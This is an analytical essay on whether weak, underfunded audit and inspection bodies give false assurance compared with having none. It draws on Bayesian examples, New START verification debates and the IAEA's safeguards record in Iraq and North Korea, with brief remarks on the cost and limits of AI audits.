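# Whether underfunded audit and inspection bodies create false assurance, compared with having no body

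## What false assurance is and when a weak inspection body does harm

An audit body is a public or private organisation that checks others against a standard and reports the result. Accounting firms examine company accounts, labour ministries inspect factories, and international agencies count nuclear material in storage. A body that visits sites is usually called an inspection body. Most people who depend on these checks never see one. They act on a clean report, which may be a certificate, a statement, or silence that they take to mean the body found no violation. Anyone who acts on a clean report, such as an investor, a customer, a government or a member of the public, is a relying party.

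No audit body finds every violation. A body's detection probability is the chance that it finds a violation that exists. False assurance is the amount by which the confidence of someone relying on a clean report exceeds what that probability justifies. For example, a bank has false assurance if it believes its inspectors catch nine violations in ten when they catch only one in three. It has none if it knows the true rate and lends accordingly, however low that rate is.

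An inspection body that cannot afford enough inspectors, travel, laboratory tests and computing time will usually find less. Some critics argue that an underfunded body is worse than none. Testing that claim means comparing the body with the no-body baseline, which is what people would believe and do if it did not exist. Comparing it with an ideal, fully staffed body is easier but does not test the claim.

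### Certificates and silence

Some audit bodies examine a particular site, company or product and certify that it meets a standard. Others only report the faults they find. A factory inspectorate that publishes violations makes no claim about the factories it never visited, but readers can easily mistake the absence of a published violation for evidence that a factory complies. The value of a certificate or of an absence of reported faults depends on coverage, the share of sites, models or transactions within the body's remit that it checks.

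Suppose that 200 of 1,000 factories break the rules, and that inspectors visit 100 factories at random, 20 of which are breaking them. If the inspectors catch 12 of those 20, they certify the other 88 factories, of which 8, or 9.1%, are in violation. Among all 988 factories with no recorded violation, 188, or 19.0%, are breaking the rules, compared with 20% of all factories before the inspections. Even though the inspectors have done nothing wrong, a reader who treats the lack of a recorded violation as equivalent to a certificate will put the violation rate at about half its actual level.

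An inspection body is also limited by its scope, meaning what it is allowed and able to examine. Inspectors who may enter only declared buildings will not find a violation in an undeclared one, even if they visit every declared building in the country. In audits of AI systems, scope depends largely on model access, meaning how much of a model an auditor may examine, from its outputs alone to its internal workings. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and staff, can examine things that an auditor who only sends in questions cannot.

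*Verification*, the opening chapter of a 1985 arms-control book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines verification as demonstrating compliance with a treaty by means of evidence. A later chapter, *The politics of verification*, adds that evidence can prove a violation, but no amount of it can prove total compliance, since something may always have escaped notice. A certificate of full compliance is therefore always a judgement about probability. A body that only reports faults avoids claiming too much, but it leaves readers to decide what it means when no faults are reported.

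### Money, independence, legal power and competence

A body is underfunded when it has less money, staff or time than it needs for the checks it claims to make. Three inspectors may have all the money they need if they say they visit thirty sites a year, but they are badly underfunded if their ministry says they watch over a thousand.

Auditing AI systems can be expensive. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, collects comments on the cost from companies and civil-society groups. Hugging Face, an AI company, listed the main costs as technical expertise, legal and standards expertise, knowledge of the setting where people use the system, data creation and annotation, and computing. A centre at the US Chamber of Commerce estimated the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another group replied that audits cost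 little compared with what developers spend on building the systems.

A larger budget does not by itself make an auditor independent, and an auditor who lacks independence may have a reason not to look. One commenter in NTIA's collection thought that market incentives, if they have any effect at all, favour lax audits. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat have measured false reports of this sort among pollution auditors paid by the polluters. A larger budget also does not extend an inspection body's legal powers. If a treaty allows eighteen inspections a year, inspectors cannot carry out more, however much money they have. Inspectors may also have time, access and honest intentions but lack the competence to recognise what is in front of them. Money fixes that only slowly, through hiring and training.

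SIPRI divides verification into gathering data, processing them, analysing them and deciding whether the event observed is a violation. An inspection body's defects affect different stages of this work. Too little money or legal power mostly reduces the data gathered, while incompetence spoils the analysis. A dependent auditor can gather and analyse data well but still fail to declare a violation. These defects often occur together, and a low detection probability looks the same from outside whatever its cause. Still, because the defects affect different stages, evidence that a captured or badly instructed auditor misled people is weak evidence about what an underfunded one does.

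### The risk left after a clean report

Let p be the chance, before any inspection, that a party is in violation, and let d be the detection probability. Ignore false alarms, so that a compliant party always gets a clean report. A violator gets one with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the risk that remains after a clean report is:

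p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The top line is the share of all parties that violate the standard but still get a clean report. The bottom line is the share of all parties that get a clean report, whether or not they comply.

If 20 of 100 companies are in violation (p = 20%) and inspectors detect 30% of violators (d = 30%), they find six. Of the 94 companies with clean reports, 14 are in violation, so the true remaining risk is 14.9%. A reader who believes that d is 90% puts that risk at 2.4%. The false assurance is the difference, 12.5 percentage points.

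Now suppose a lender accepts only risks below 10%, the limit it would set if a loan to a compliant company earned 1 and a loan to a violator lost 9. With no audit body, it faces a 20% risk and doesn't lend. With a clean report that it reads correctly, it faces a 14.9% risk and still doesn't lend. If it misreads the report, it thinks the risk is 2.4% and lends. Lending to all 94 companies earns 80 and loses 126, leaving the lender 46 worse off than if nobody had inspected anything. A clean report would have justified the loans only if d had been above about 56%.

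The lender's limit matters a great deal to this result. With the same inspectors and the same misreading, other relying parties come out unharmed or better off:

| Highest risk the relying party accepts | With no body | After a clean report, misread | Effect of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4% | Abstains | Abstains | None |
| 2.4% to 14.9% | Abstains | Proceeds, wrongly | Harm |
| 14.9% to 20% | Abstains | Proceeds, rightly | Gain |
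| Above 20% | Proceeds with all 100 | Proceeds with 94 | Gain: avoids six violators |

People who would have gone ahead anyway can only gain from this inspection, because it removes six bad companies and changes nothing else. The harm falls on cautious people who would have stayed out without the clean report.

Deterrence, which prevents violations by making inspected parties fear detection, can remove the harm altogether. If the inspectors' existence halves p to 10%, they find three of the ten remaining violators, and 7 of the 97 clean reports are wrong, a true risk of 7.2%. A lender who misreads the report and lends now makes the same decision as one who reads it correctly, so the misreading does no harm. A smaller effect would also be enough, because with d still at 30%, the true risk falls to 10% once p falls to 13.7%.

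Even an attentive reader cannot reliably tell from the number of faults found that the detection probability, d, is low. Six violations found in 100 companies could mean that weak inspectors missed many others or that excellent inspectors found nearly all there were. SIPRI describes the same difficulty in counting mobile missiles, where one set of observations can statistically confirm both the hypothesis that the other side is complying and the hypothesis that it is cheating. Somebody has to measure d separately, for example by planting known violations and seeing how many the inspectors find.

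### When information cannot hurt

The lender who reads correctly and loses nothing is an example of a general result. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) compared sources of information, which he called experiments. He defined experiment A as more informative than experiment B if any pattern of expected losses attainable with B is also attainable with A, whatever actions are open to the decision-maker. He proved that A is more informative whenever someone could reproduce B's results by adding random noise to A's.

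Inspection bodies fit this scheme well. Randomly discarding two of every three violations that a 90% body finds leaves the output of a 30% body, so the 90% body is at least as good for every relying party, whatever the stakes. Likewise, a 30% body is at least as good as none, because anyone can ignore its report. A single decision-maker who reads free information correctly therefore cannot expect to lose by having it, though any particular clean report may still precede a disaster. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) added that with only two possible states of the world, the comparison depends on two kinds of error. For an audit these are false alarms and missed violations, so if there are no false alarms, d alone ranks the bodies.

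That result depends heavily on correct reading. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer 2023, revised 2026) examines people who do not follow Bayes' rule. In its example, a decision-maker gains 20 by acting in a good state and loses 30 by acting in a bad one, and so should act only if the good state is at least 60% likely. That probability starts at 50%, and a favourable signal should raise it to 56.25%, which is too low to act on. A person who overreacts raises it to 62.5%, acts, and loses 1.875 on average each time. The equivalent in inspections is a body that finds 22% of violations and a reader who thinks it finds 40%, so the error does not have to be large to do harm.

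Whitmeyer also reports an asymmetry between overreacting and underreacting to information, which he credits to earlier work by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri. For a person who overreacts, there is always some decision in which information does unlimited damage compared with having none. A person who underreacts, moving only part of the way that the evidence warrants, misses opportunities but can never do worse than with no information. In this sense, a weak inspection body is safe if its readers are sceptical. Some readers are, and inspection does not always raise confidence in the people inspected. SIPRI describes an experiment in which student supervisors could watch one worker closely but could not easily watch another. Both workers produced the same amount, but when the supervisors chose whom to watch next, almost all of them treated the one they had watched less as more trustworthy.

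Blackwell's result also concerns one person deciding alone, while audit results are usually public. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) showed how the value of information may change when everybody learns it at once. He imagined identical people who own claims to corn in two possible futures and can trade those claims but cannot produce anything. One person who secretly learns which future will occur can make a large profit by trading. If everybody learns it, prices adjust until nobody wants to trade, so everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway and the community should pay nothing for the forecast. Public foreknowledge becomes valuable again once people can also invest, because they can put their resources to use for the future that will occur.

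Information can also have a negative value, meaning that it does harm. The economist Jacques Drèze identified this possibility first, and Hirshleifer then formalised it. In what economists call the Hirshleifer effect, early public news can destroy insurance that people would have wanted, because nobody can insure against an event that is no longer uncertain. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, sets out conditions under which public information is undesirable for society even when it is free and precise. Lost insurance is probably a minor concern for most audit bodies, but their public reports also change how other people behave, and Blackwell's result does not cover those reactions.

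### Four routes to harm

Blackwell's result protects a relying party only if four conditions hold. The party must know d, its other sources of information must stay as they were, a clean report must not change who pays when something goes wrong, and the inspected parties must behave as they would have without the body. A weak body can do harm if any of these conditions fails, through misreading, displacement, legal shelter and adaptation respectively.

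Misreading is the lender's error in the example above. It occurs only if a reader overestimates d and makes a different decision as a result. Certificates seldom include the inspection body's budget, staffing or coverage, so a reader often has little to go on except the body's name.

Displacement is the weakening of other checks, such as private scrutiny or stricter law, because a body exists. Suppose journalists, customers and competitors would together find 50% of violations with no audit body in place. After a body that finds 30% is set up, they relax and find only 20%. If the two sets of checks work independently, together they find 44%, and the chance of a violation when no check has found one rises from 11.1% to 12.3%. This can happen even if nobody misreads the audit results. In this example, the body does net harm only if the share found by the other checks falls steeply, from 50%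 to below about 29%.

People have long feared displacement, sometimes for poor reasons. John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State in the 1950s, worried that agreements with Moscow would affect public opinion and make it harder for the country to keep up its guard. SIPRI portrays him as someone no Soviet behaviour could have persuaded, and cites a study that found no correlation between what the Soviet Union did and what he said about it. People who warn of false assurance may sincerely fear it, or may be looking for a respectable way to oppose an agreement they dislike for other reasons.

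A certificate gives legal shelter when it protects its holder in court or before a regulator. With no inspection body, a violator whose product hurts somebody faces the full penalty. If a certificate softens the penalty, the temptation to violate grows, and p may rise. A related advantage is credibility in a legal proceeding. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines software that American forensic laboratories use to judge whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in casework, and a national standard, ASB 018, governs those tests. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards and counted this in favour of admitting its results as evidence.

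Jin and colleagues then read five public audit reports from laboratories of different sizes and judged that all five could pass as compliant but fell short of the standard's own goals. The standard's drafters wanted laboratories to restrict use of the software wherever it failed in testing, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. They also left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. Much of the problem was the standard's wording, which required laboratories to "address" or "consider" a subject and so let them comply with little or no testing of it.

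This is called audit washing, which means using an inadequate audit to lend credibility to a system that does not deserve it. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) make the same charge against AI auditing in general, arguing that current approaches can be "actively harmful" and that internal audits easily become "safety-washing". The forensic case supports them only in part. Jin and colleagues did not test whether judges would have been more careful without a standard, and vague drafting by a standards board is a different problem from underfunding. Laboratory testing has also worked against prosecutors, because a court can enforce the limits that an audit states. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range in which the laboratories had shown that it worked.

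Once inspected parties know the test, they can adapt by moving violations to where nobody looks or by preparing for the visit. If half the violators in the earlier example learn to do this perfectly, the detection probability d falls from 30% to 15%, and the true risk after a clean report rises to 17.5%. That is still slightly below the 20% risk with no inspection body, so adaptation alone mostly makes a body less useful. It does harm when readers keep trusting the old detection probability, or when hiding a violation from inspectors also hides it from everyone else.

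### What a thin body can still do

Against these routes stand the violations that even a weak body finds, the ones that it deters, and the possibility of improving it later.

How much detection is enough depends on the purpose. In SIPRI's example of a ban on nuclear tests, a government that wants to be sure that no test has taken place might demand a 90% chance of detecting one, while a government that wants to discourage testing might accept 30%, if that risk would be enough to put off a potential violator. The institute saw no objective way to choose between these views. The same inspectors can therefore deter violations without being able to assure anyone that none has occurred. A calculating violator holds back when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. At 90% the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain, but at 30% it must be more than 3.3 times as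 large. An understaffed body therefore deters only where penalties are heavy and certain enough to make up for the lack of inspectors. Legal shelter weakens this deterrence by making penalties lighter or less certain.

Detection probability also varies with the size of the violation. Harold Brown, US Secretary of Defense under President Carter, told the Senate that the Soviets would face a "double bind" if they cheated on the SALT II strategic arms treaty, because cheating small enough to stay hidden would not matter militarily, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time for a response. Where this holds, a low average d is less alarming because the violations inspectors miss are mostly minor. Whether it holds is often disputed. For example, a proposal discussed by SIPRI to halt production of nuclear explosive material would have allowed monitoring that could miss output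 equal to 1% of the American stockpile every year, which is enough for at least 1,000 weapons.

The case for strengthening a body that already exists is harder to quantify. An existing body has a legal basis, trained people and some experience of what does not work, all of which a government starting from nothing must build. The treaty record offers some support for this case. SIPRI found that verification measures slowly but steadily became more varied and stricter between the 1920s and the 1980s, though across successive treaties and not within one body. It also regretted that the provisions for exchanging seismic data in two unratified test-ban treaties had never come into operation, since experience with them might have helped in verifying a complete ban. Displacement can prevent a body from being strengthened, because a legislature that believes the problem is under control has little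 reason to vote the body more money.

### The New START argument

One of the clearest statements that weak verification can be worse than none comes from the debate over New START, a treaty with Russia to limit strategic nuclear weapons that the US Senate was considering in July 2010. In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010) criticised the treaty's inspection terms in remarks for a panel at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington. She had run the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009. Her worst case was a treaty that is hard to verify, with a partner who has cheated before, that restricts what America can do and leaves it few ways to respond to a violation. She argued that it is even worse if people do not understand how weak the verification is. That would "inevitably lead to a false sense of security", and governments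 would pursue other answers to the threat with less rigour and urgency.

This argument is misreading followed by displacement, and its logic holds. "Inevitably" is too strong, though, since the harm occurs only if a reader both overestimates the inspections and changes course because of it. DeSutter had some evidence that US officials were overselling the treaty, which bears on whether the government was such a reader. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had testified that the United States would for the first time monitor the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles. DeSutter replied that the treaty set no limit for any individual missile, so inspectors who found six warheads where they expected two would have found no violation and would know nothing about the other missiles. Officials also pointed out that 18 inspections a year across 27 sites gave almost twice as many per site as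 the previous treaty, START, had allowed across 73. That comparison does not address her main objection, which was to scope rather than coverage.

Still, a government with its own satellites and a Senate that hears hostile witnesses is better placed than most relying parties to resist misreading. American opinion also leaned towards distrust, at least in earlier decades. In a 1980 poll that SIPRI cites, 90% of respondents favoured arms talks with the Soviet Union, and about half of those expected the Soviets to break whatever they signed. If anything, people this distrustful underreact to assurance. On displacement, DeSutter said that America's satellite capability was already "broken", but she did not show that the treaty had caused this or would make it worse. The treaty protected satellite monitoring by forbidding interference with it, although by her account it still permitted concealment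 at missile bases.

Her most detailed points concern adaptation. Inspectors could examine scrapped weapons only within a set period, so Russia could scrap them at several sites at once and keep inspectors from reaching some in time. Each side chose which missile tests it would share flight data from, and each put its own identifying marks on its missiles, a system she called "verification by paint". If one side thought the other's method of disabling weapons was inadequate, the other only had to demonstrate it to a joint commission and could then use it to remove weapons from the count, even if the objector was not convinced. These claims about the treaty's text bear on how low d might be, but they do not establish that anybody would overestimate it.

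DeSutter's choice of comparison is also open to question. She asked whether any treaty is better than no treaty, but then measured New START mainly against the original START, which it plainly fell short of. Clinton argued that refusing to ratify would leave no strategic arms agreement with Russia. Brown had met the same problem in the SALT II hearings, when a senator who disliked the phrase "adequately verifiable" asked how Mrs Brown would feel about a husband who was adequately faithful. Brown replied that he supposed it "would depend upon the alternative offered". In 2010 the alternative was no inspections and no limits to inspect against. Even if all of DeSutter's objections were correct, they would not show that Washington would have known more about Russian missiles without the treaty.

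## Nuclear inspections and Iraq before 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not using their material to make weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept these inspections, known as safeguards, on all its nuclear material. Iraq was a member, and before 1991 the agency had reported no violation there. After the Gulf War that year, inspectors with far wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it close to the sites the agency had been visiting.

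### What the inspectors checked

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, compares safeguards to a bank audit. Each government kept accounts of its nuclear material and told the agency what it held, where, and what it had moved. Inspectors then counted, weighed and sampled the material and compared the results with the government's accounts. They also put tamper-proof seals on containers and installed cameras in storage areas. If more material was missing than measurement error could explain, the agency had to find out why.

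The International Atomic Energy Agency defined a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. It aimed for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of that much, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. These targets were lenient. The US Department of Energy stated in 1994 that 4 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a weapon. The agency estimated that a state might turn pure plutonium oxide into a bomb component in a week, but its goal was to detect missing plutonium within a month.

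The agency often fell short even of these targets. In 1979 it fully met only 27% of its inspection goals overall, and 60% of those for material directly usable in weapons. By 1984 those figures had risen to 53% and 71%, and in 1990 it met 81% of its goals at major facilities. A country seldom lost its clean report because the agency had missed a goal, since the agency could usually satisfy itself later, for example at the next stocktaking, that nothing had gone missing.

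All of these figures concern declared material at declared sites. Iraq put most of its effort into facilities it never declared. It also made a small amount of plutonium, far less than 8 kilograms, by irradiating undeclared uranium at an installation the agency inspected. Nobody outside Iraq found out about the plutonium until after the war.

Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency from 1985 to 2013, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the restriction to declared material was practical, not legal. The standard safeguards agreement gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material. Governments negotiating that text in 1970 and 1971 rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to material a state had reported. The agency could also request a "special inspection"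 of an undeclared site, but it had never done so before 1991.

In June 1981, a US Senate hearing examined Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor earlier that month. Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, testified that an inspector had to prepare himself mentally "to ignore the many signs that may indicate the presence of clandestine activities" next door to the reactor he was visiting. Ten years later, after the discoveries in Iraq, an unnamed IAEA official conceded that the agency's training of inspectors might have been too narrow.

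### What governments concluded from the clean reports

Until 1990 the agency's official statements consistently expressed confidence that states were keeping to their safeguards agreements. The agency added the necessary caveats that it was speaking only of declared material and could not rule out undeclared installations. It was also willing to withhold a clean report. In 1981 and 1982 it announced that it could not confirm compliance at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. India settled the matter quickly, while Pakistan took two years to accept the extra equipment the agency wanted.

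Governments seem to have been less careful than the agency. A draft text from the 1990 NPT review conference, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, credited safeguards with a key role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The war that exposed Iraq's cheating began a few months later. According to the Office's study, many people had thought of cheating on the treaty as an abstract and distant threat until the cases of Iraq and North Korea.

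However, a diplomatic draft is weak evidence of what any one government privately believed about Iraq, since delegates may praise a system because they want to keep it. The agency's visits plainly did not reassure Israel, which bombed a reactor that was under inspection. Still, the draft suggests that governments took the absence of reported violations as proof that the system worked. Inspectors checked only declared material, so they would have reported much the same whether or not Iraq was building a bomb elsewhere.

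There are also signs of displacement, though here it was the agency's own inspections that suffered. Some observers argue that member states saw no need to press the agency to be more forceful because no significant violation had come to light, and that some objected when it tried to be more intrusive. On this account, the clean record helped to keep inspections narrow, which in turn kept violations from being found. The argument is plausible, but governments had another reason to resist intrusive inspections, since they would be subject to them too.

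### How inspection effort buys detection

Suppose that a store holds N sealed containers and that its operator has falsified r of them. Inspectors open n containers at random and always recognise a false one when they open it. Each false container escapes the sample with a chance of about 1 − n/N, so all r of them escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself r times. If β is the chance of a miss that the inspectors are willing to tolerate, the number of containers they must open is about:

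n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

If 5 of 100 containers are false, inspectors who open 10 have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. Opening 20 raises the chance to 68%, and opening 45 raises it to about 95%. The first 10 containers therefore add 42 percentage points, while the last 25 add only 27. An underfunded inspection body can still do quite well, since it has a two-in-five chance of catching a cheat with less than a quarter of the work needed for 95% detection. On deterrence, the Office of Technology Assessment similarly argues that a government facing even a 10% chance of detection cannot be more than 90% confident of getting away with cheating.

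The chance of detection depends on the number of false containers as well as the number of inspectors. If each container holds 2 kilograms of plutonium, a government that wants 8 kilograms has to falsify four, and inspectors need to open 44 of the 100 for a 90% chance of finding a false one. If 4 kilograms is enough for a bomb, the government has to falsify only two, and inspectors need to open 69. The United States was reluctant to press for a lower threshold largely because of this extra work. Without more money, a stricter standard would have left the agency even further from meeting its goals.

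The formula applies only to containers that inspectors can open. Suppose that 60% of violations occur outside declared sites. Inspectors who detect 95% of the violations inside declared sites will detect 38% of all violations (0.95 × 0.40), while those who open only 10 containers in 100 will detect about 17%. More money can raise detection from 17% to 38%, but never above 40%. By the remaining-risk formula, a reader who initially saw a 20% chance that a country was committing violations should still put the risk at 13.4% after a clean report from the better-funded inspectors. A reader who assumes that the 95% detection rate applies to the whole country will put it at 1.2%.

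Iraq was further from the ideal than this example, because nearly all of its programme lay outside the declared sites.

### Plants too large to measure

At some declared sites, the obstacle was the difficulty of measuring the material, not the number of inspectors or their scope. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, so the material moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid and inspectors cannot count containers. They have to compare measurements of what went in and what came out, and each measurement has an error.

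A loss has a 90% chance of being detected, with false alarms kept to 5%, only if it is at least about 2.9 times the standard deviation of the measurements, the usual gauge of their error. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms at those rates therefore requires an error of no more than about 2.7 kilograms over the whole accounting period. The Office of Technology Assessment used an error of 80 kilograms a year as an illustration. With an error that large, the theft of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

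The office concluded that the agency's existing methods probably could not reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant that processed much more than 100 tons of spent fuel annually. No plant of that size was yet under full safeguards, but Japan was building one at Rokkasho-mura. The agency had neither shown that it could safeguard such a plant nor considered whether it might be unable to.

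One option in the study was for the agency to declare that plants above a certain size could not be adequately safeguarded. Governments that built them would have to accept public statements that the agency could not certify their compliance. This would have prevented false assurance and cost almost nothing. Other specialists thought it was too pessimistic. Stolen plutonium has to leave the building somehow, so cameras, seals and checks on the plant's design add protection that the accounts do not show. A thief also cannot know in advance whether measurement error will hide an 80-kilogram theft or double the apparent loss to 160 kilograms. Still, nobody could say how much protection the cameras and seals added, so the agency could not give a detection probability for the plant as a whole.

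### Forty years of tight budgets

From 1985 the agency's main contributors held its safeguards budget to zero real growth, so it could rise only to cover higher prices and salaries. Each new country or plant under safeguards therefore left less money for the existing ones. Members approved a modest increase for 1992, but the agency never received it because the former Soviet Union, which had supplied about 13% of the budget, contributed nothing that year. The United States, the largest contributor, routinely paid at least nine months late because of the timing of its own budget year.

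By 1994 the agency had $68.6 million for safeguards at some 900 installations, or about $76,000 each. Safeguards equipment for Rokkasho-mura alone was expected to cost tens of millions of dollars. The agency allocated its effort by the quantity of nuclear material, so a large share of its money went to Japan, Germany and Canada, which few people feared would build a bomb. Its statute forbade it to discriminate between members by concentrating on those that looked suspicious.

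The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, has examined the IAEA several times since. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) found that members expected a much stronger safeguards system at no extra cost, with savings on routine inspections paying for the search for secret sites. The IAEA had no long-term estimate of the new system's cost and no criteria for judging whether it worked.

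Seven years later, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) reported the first real increase in the safeguards budget in twenty years, about $19 million over four years. The auditors were now more worried about staffing. Many senior inspectors and managers were due to retire within five years, and the agency was slow to fill important posts. It had refused to hire an expert with rare skills in analysing environmental samples because he was over its retirement age, so the United States employed him as a part-time consultant to the agency. The agency still had no system for measuring how well it detected undeclared activities.

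Complaints continued after the increase. In 2007 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, warned his board that the safeguards function was "being eroded over time" and that the agency's laboratories were full of outdated equipment, according to Arms Control Today's *ElBaradei*. A US official replied that the urgency of his case was "not proven". Directors of public bodies obviously have an interest in giving such warnings. But without a measure of how well the safeguards detected violations, neither ElBaradei nor the official could show who was right.

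According to the trade newsletter WTTL's summary of a later GAO report, by 2022 the IAEA relied on voluntary contributions for some of its safeguards needs, but its own rules did not allow it to spend them on inspectors' salaries. The number of inspectors therefore still depended on a regular budget with no real growth.

| Year | Safeguards budget | Share of regular budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
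| 1994 | $68.6 million | 34% | Office of Technology Assessment |
| 2004 | $115.2 million | 38% | GAO |
| 2007 | Under $145 million | At most 39% | Arms Control Today |
| 2022 | About $161 million | 39% | WTTL |

These amounts are in the dollars of each year, and changes in exchange rates also affect them, so they greatly overstate any real growth.

The agency's latest problem is late payment. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, reports that the United States and China together owe 45% of the annual budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time. The article gives a figure of roughly $250 million, which is probably their combined share, since the whole regular budget was already about $418 million in 2022. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the current director general, said the agency would be unable to meet its legal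 obligations unless it received significant payments soon. The article says about 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year, though the 800 may include safeguards staff who do not inspect.

### Whether money or mandate failed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency was short of money in the 1980s, but this explains little of its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. In 1990, the year before the program was discovered, the agency met a larger share of its inspection goals at major facilities than it had in 1986. Even if it had met all of them, its inspectors would still have been measuring declared material while Iraq worked on weapons elsewhere.

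The agency's later work is better evidence. In 1992, with no real increase in its budget, it caught North Korea making false declarations. Its instructions had changed after Iraq, when its board affirmed that it was entitled to look for undeclared material, use information from outside sources and demand special inspections. This new work may have hurt its other inspections, since the share of goals it met at major facilities fell from 81% in 1990 to 69% in 1992. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that members had not given the agency enough money to hunt for secret sites without weakening its other inspections.

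Some of the information that might have exposed Iraq would also have been cheap. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, claimed that if governments had been reporting their exports and imports of nuclear equipment and material, the agency would probably have asked Iraq for explanations and visits. Blix was defending his organisation, and Iraq might have given a convincing false explanation. But the agency lacked those reports because governments had never agreed to supply them.

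Lack of money probably mattered more for the small amount of plutonium that Iraq made at an inspected installation, since more frequent or thorough visits might have caught it. It would also have limited what the agency could do with a wider mandate, because searching a country takes laboratories, analysts and intelligence. Still, inspections in Iraq failed mainly because of the agency's mandate. The agency had the legal right to look further, but its members did not want it to. The case is therefore strong evidence that narrow scope can create false assurance, but only weak evidence that underfunding can.

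### What would have happened without the agency

The system's weakness was foreseeable. In March 1946 a board of American consultants warned that inspecting nuclear industries run by national governments "will not be an adequate safeguard" (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). The consultants wanted an international organisation to run the dangerous plants. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control, and the agency that eventually emerged was much weaker than the consultants had proposed.

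Nuclear technology was already spreading when safeguards began, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought it would probably have spread without them, but with nobody inspecting it. A government that wanted a bomb could then have taken material straight from its civilian plants. With safeguards in place, states that pursued weapons, including India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq, made their material at undeclared sites instead. This defeated the inspectors, but it also forced Iraq to build a second nuclear industry in secret, so even inspections that found nothing made a bomb more expensive.

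The strongest reason to think that safeguards did harm is the NPT's bargain, under which members that give up nuclear weapons are entitled to share in peaceful nuclear technology. Much of that technology is also useful for making bombs. A clean report could therefore help a country buy it, and members sometimes came under pressure within the agency not to withhold it. Exporting countries evidently decided that their controls had been too loose. In April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 27 members, agreed to restrict sales of equipment in 65 categories with both civilian and nuclear-weapon uses. But this does not show that Iraq's clean record led to any particular sale, or that sellers would have been more careful if no agency had existed.

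### North Korea, Iraq again and the Additional Protocol

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but took six years to conclude the safeguards agreement that the treaty requires within eighteen months. Inspectors arrived in 1992 and took samples at its nuclear sites. Their analysis did not match the government's declaration about the plutonium it had produced. The agency, which had also received intelligence from member states, then asked to inspect two suspected waste sites that North Korea had not declared.

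North Korea refused access to the sites. In February 1993 the agency's board called access "essential and urgent". The UN Security Council has the power to enforce such demands, but it had still taken no action against North Korea when the Office of Technology Assessment published its study two years later. So the agency detected the violation but could not correct it. Having inspectors was still better than having none, because the United States would almost certainly not have been able to visit those buildings and collect the samples itself.

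The agency was right about Iraq in 2003. It told the Security Council that it could not prove a negative, even with the special powers the council had granted it. But it had searched for signs that Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons programme and found none, so it could conclude with a high degree of confidence that the programme had not restarted. The United States, which had claimed otherwise, invaded anyway. It trusted a clean report too little and disregarded what the inspectors had learned. The episode is weaker evidence about ordinary safeguards, because few countries are subject to inspections backed by the Security Council.

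Blix and his staff spent much of the 1990s trying to give the agency better tools in ordinary countries. Existing agreements already allowed some changes, such as judging a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one facility at a time. Others needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the board approved a model text for it, the Additional Protocol. A government that adopts the protocol must tell the agency much more about its nuclear industry, including its research, and give inspectors access to more buildings and to places where they suspect undeclared activities. Inspectors can come at short notice and take environmental samples over a wider area. The protocol made this wider access routine. Before it, the agency already had the right to look for undeclared material, as Rockwood stresses in the Arms Control Association article, but its main tool was the special inspection,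 which a government could delay or refuse.

The nuclear inspectorate is a good example of a weak inspection body that governments later strengthened. Because the agency already existed, they did not have to negotiate a new treaty, recruit inspectors or persuade countries to admit inspectors for the first time. Biological weapons had no inspectorate, and governments later refused to create one. But the nuclear reforms came only after a war had uncovered what the inspectors had missed, and the agency's existence may also have delayed those reforms if the clean inspection record had helped to reassure governments.

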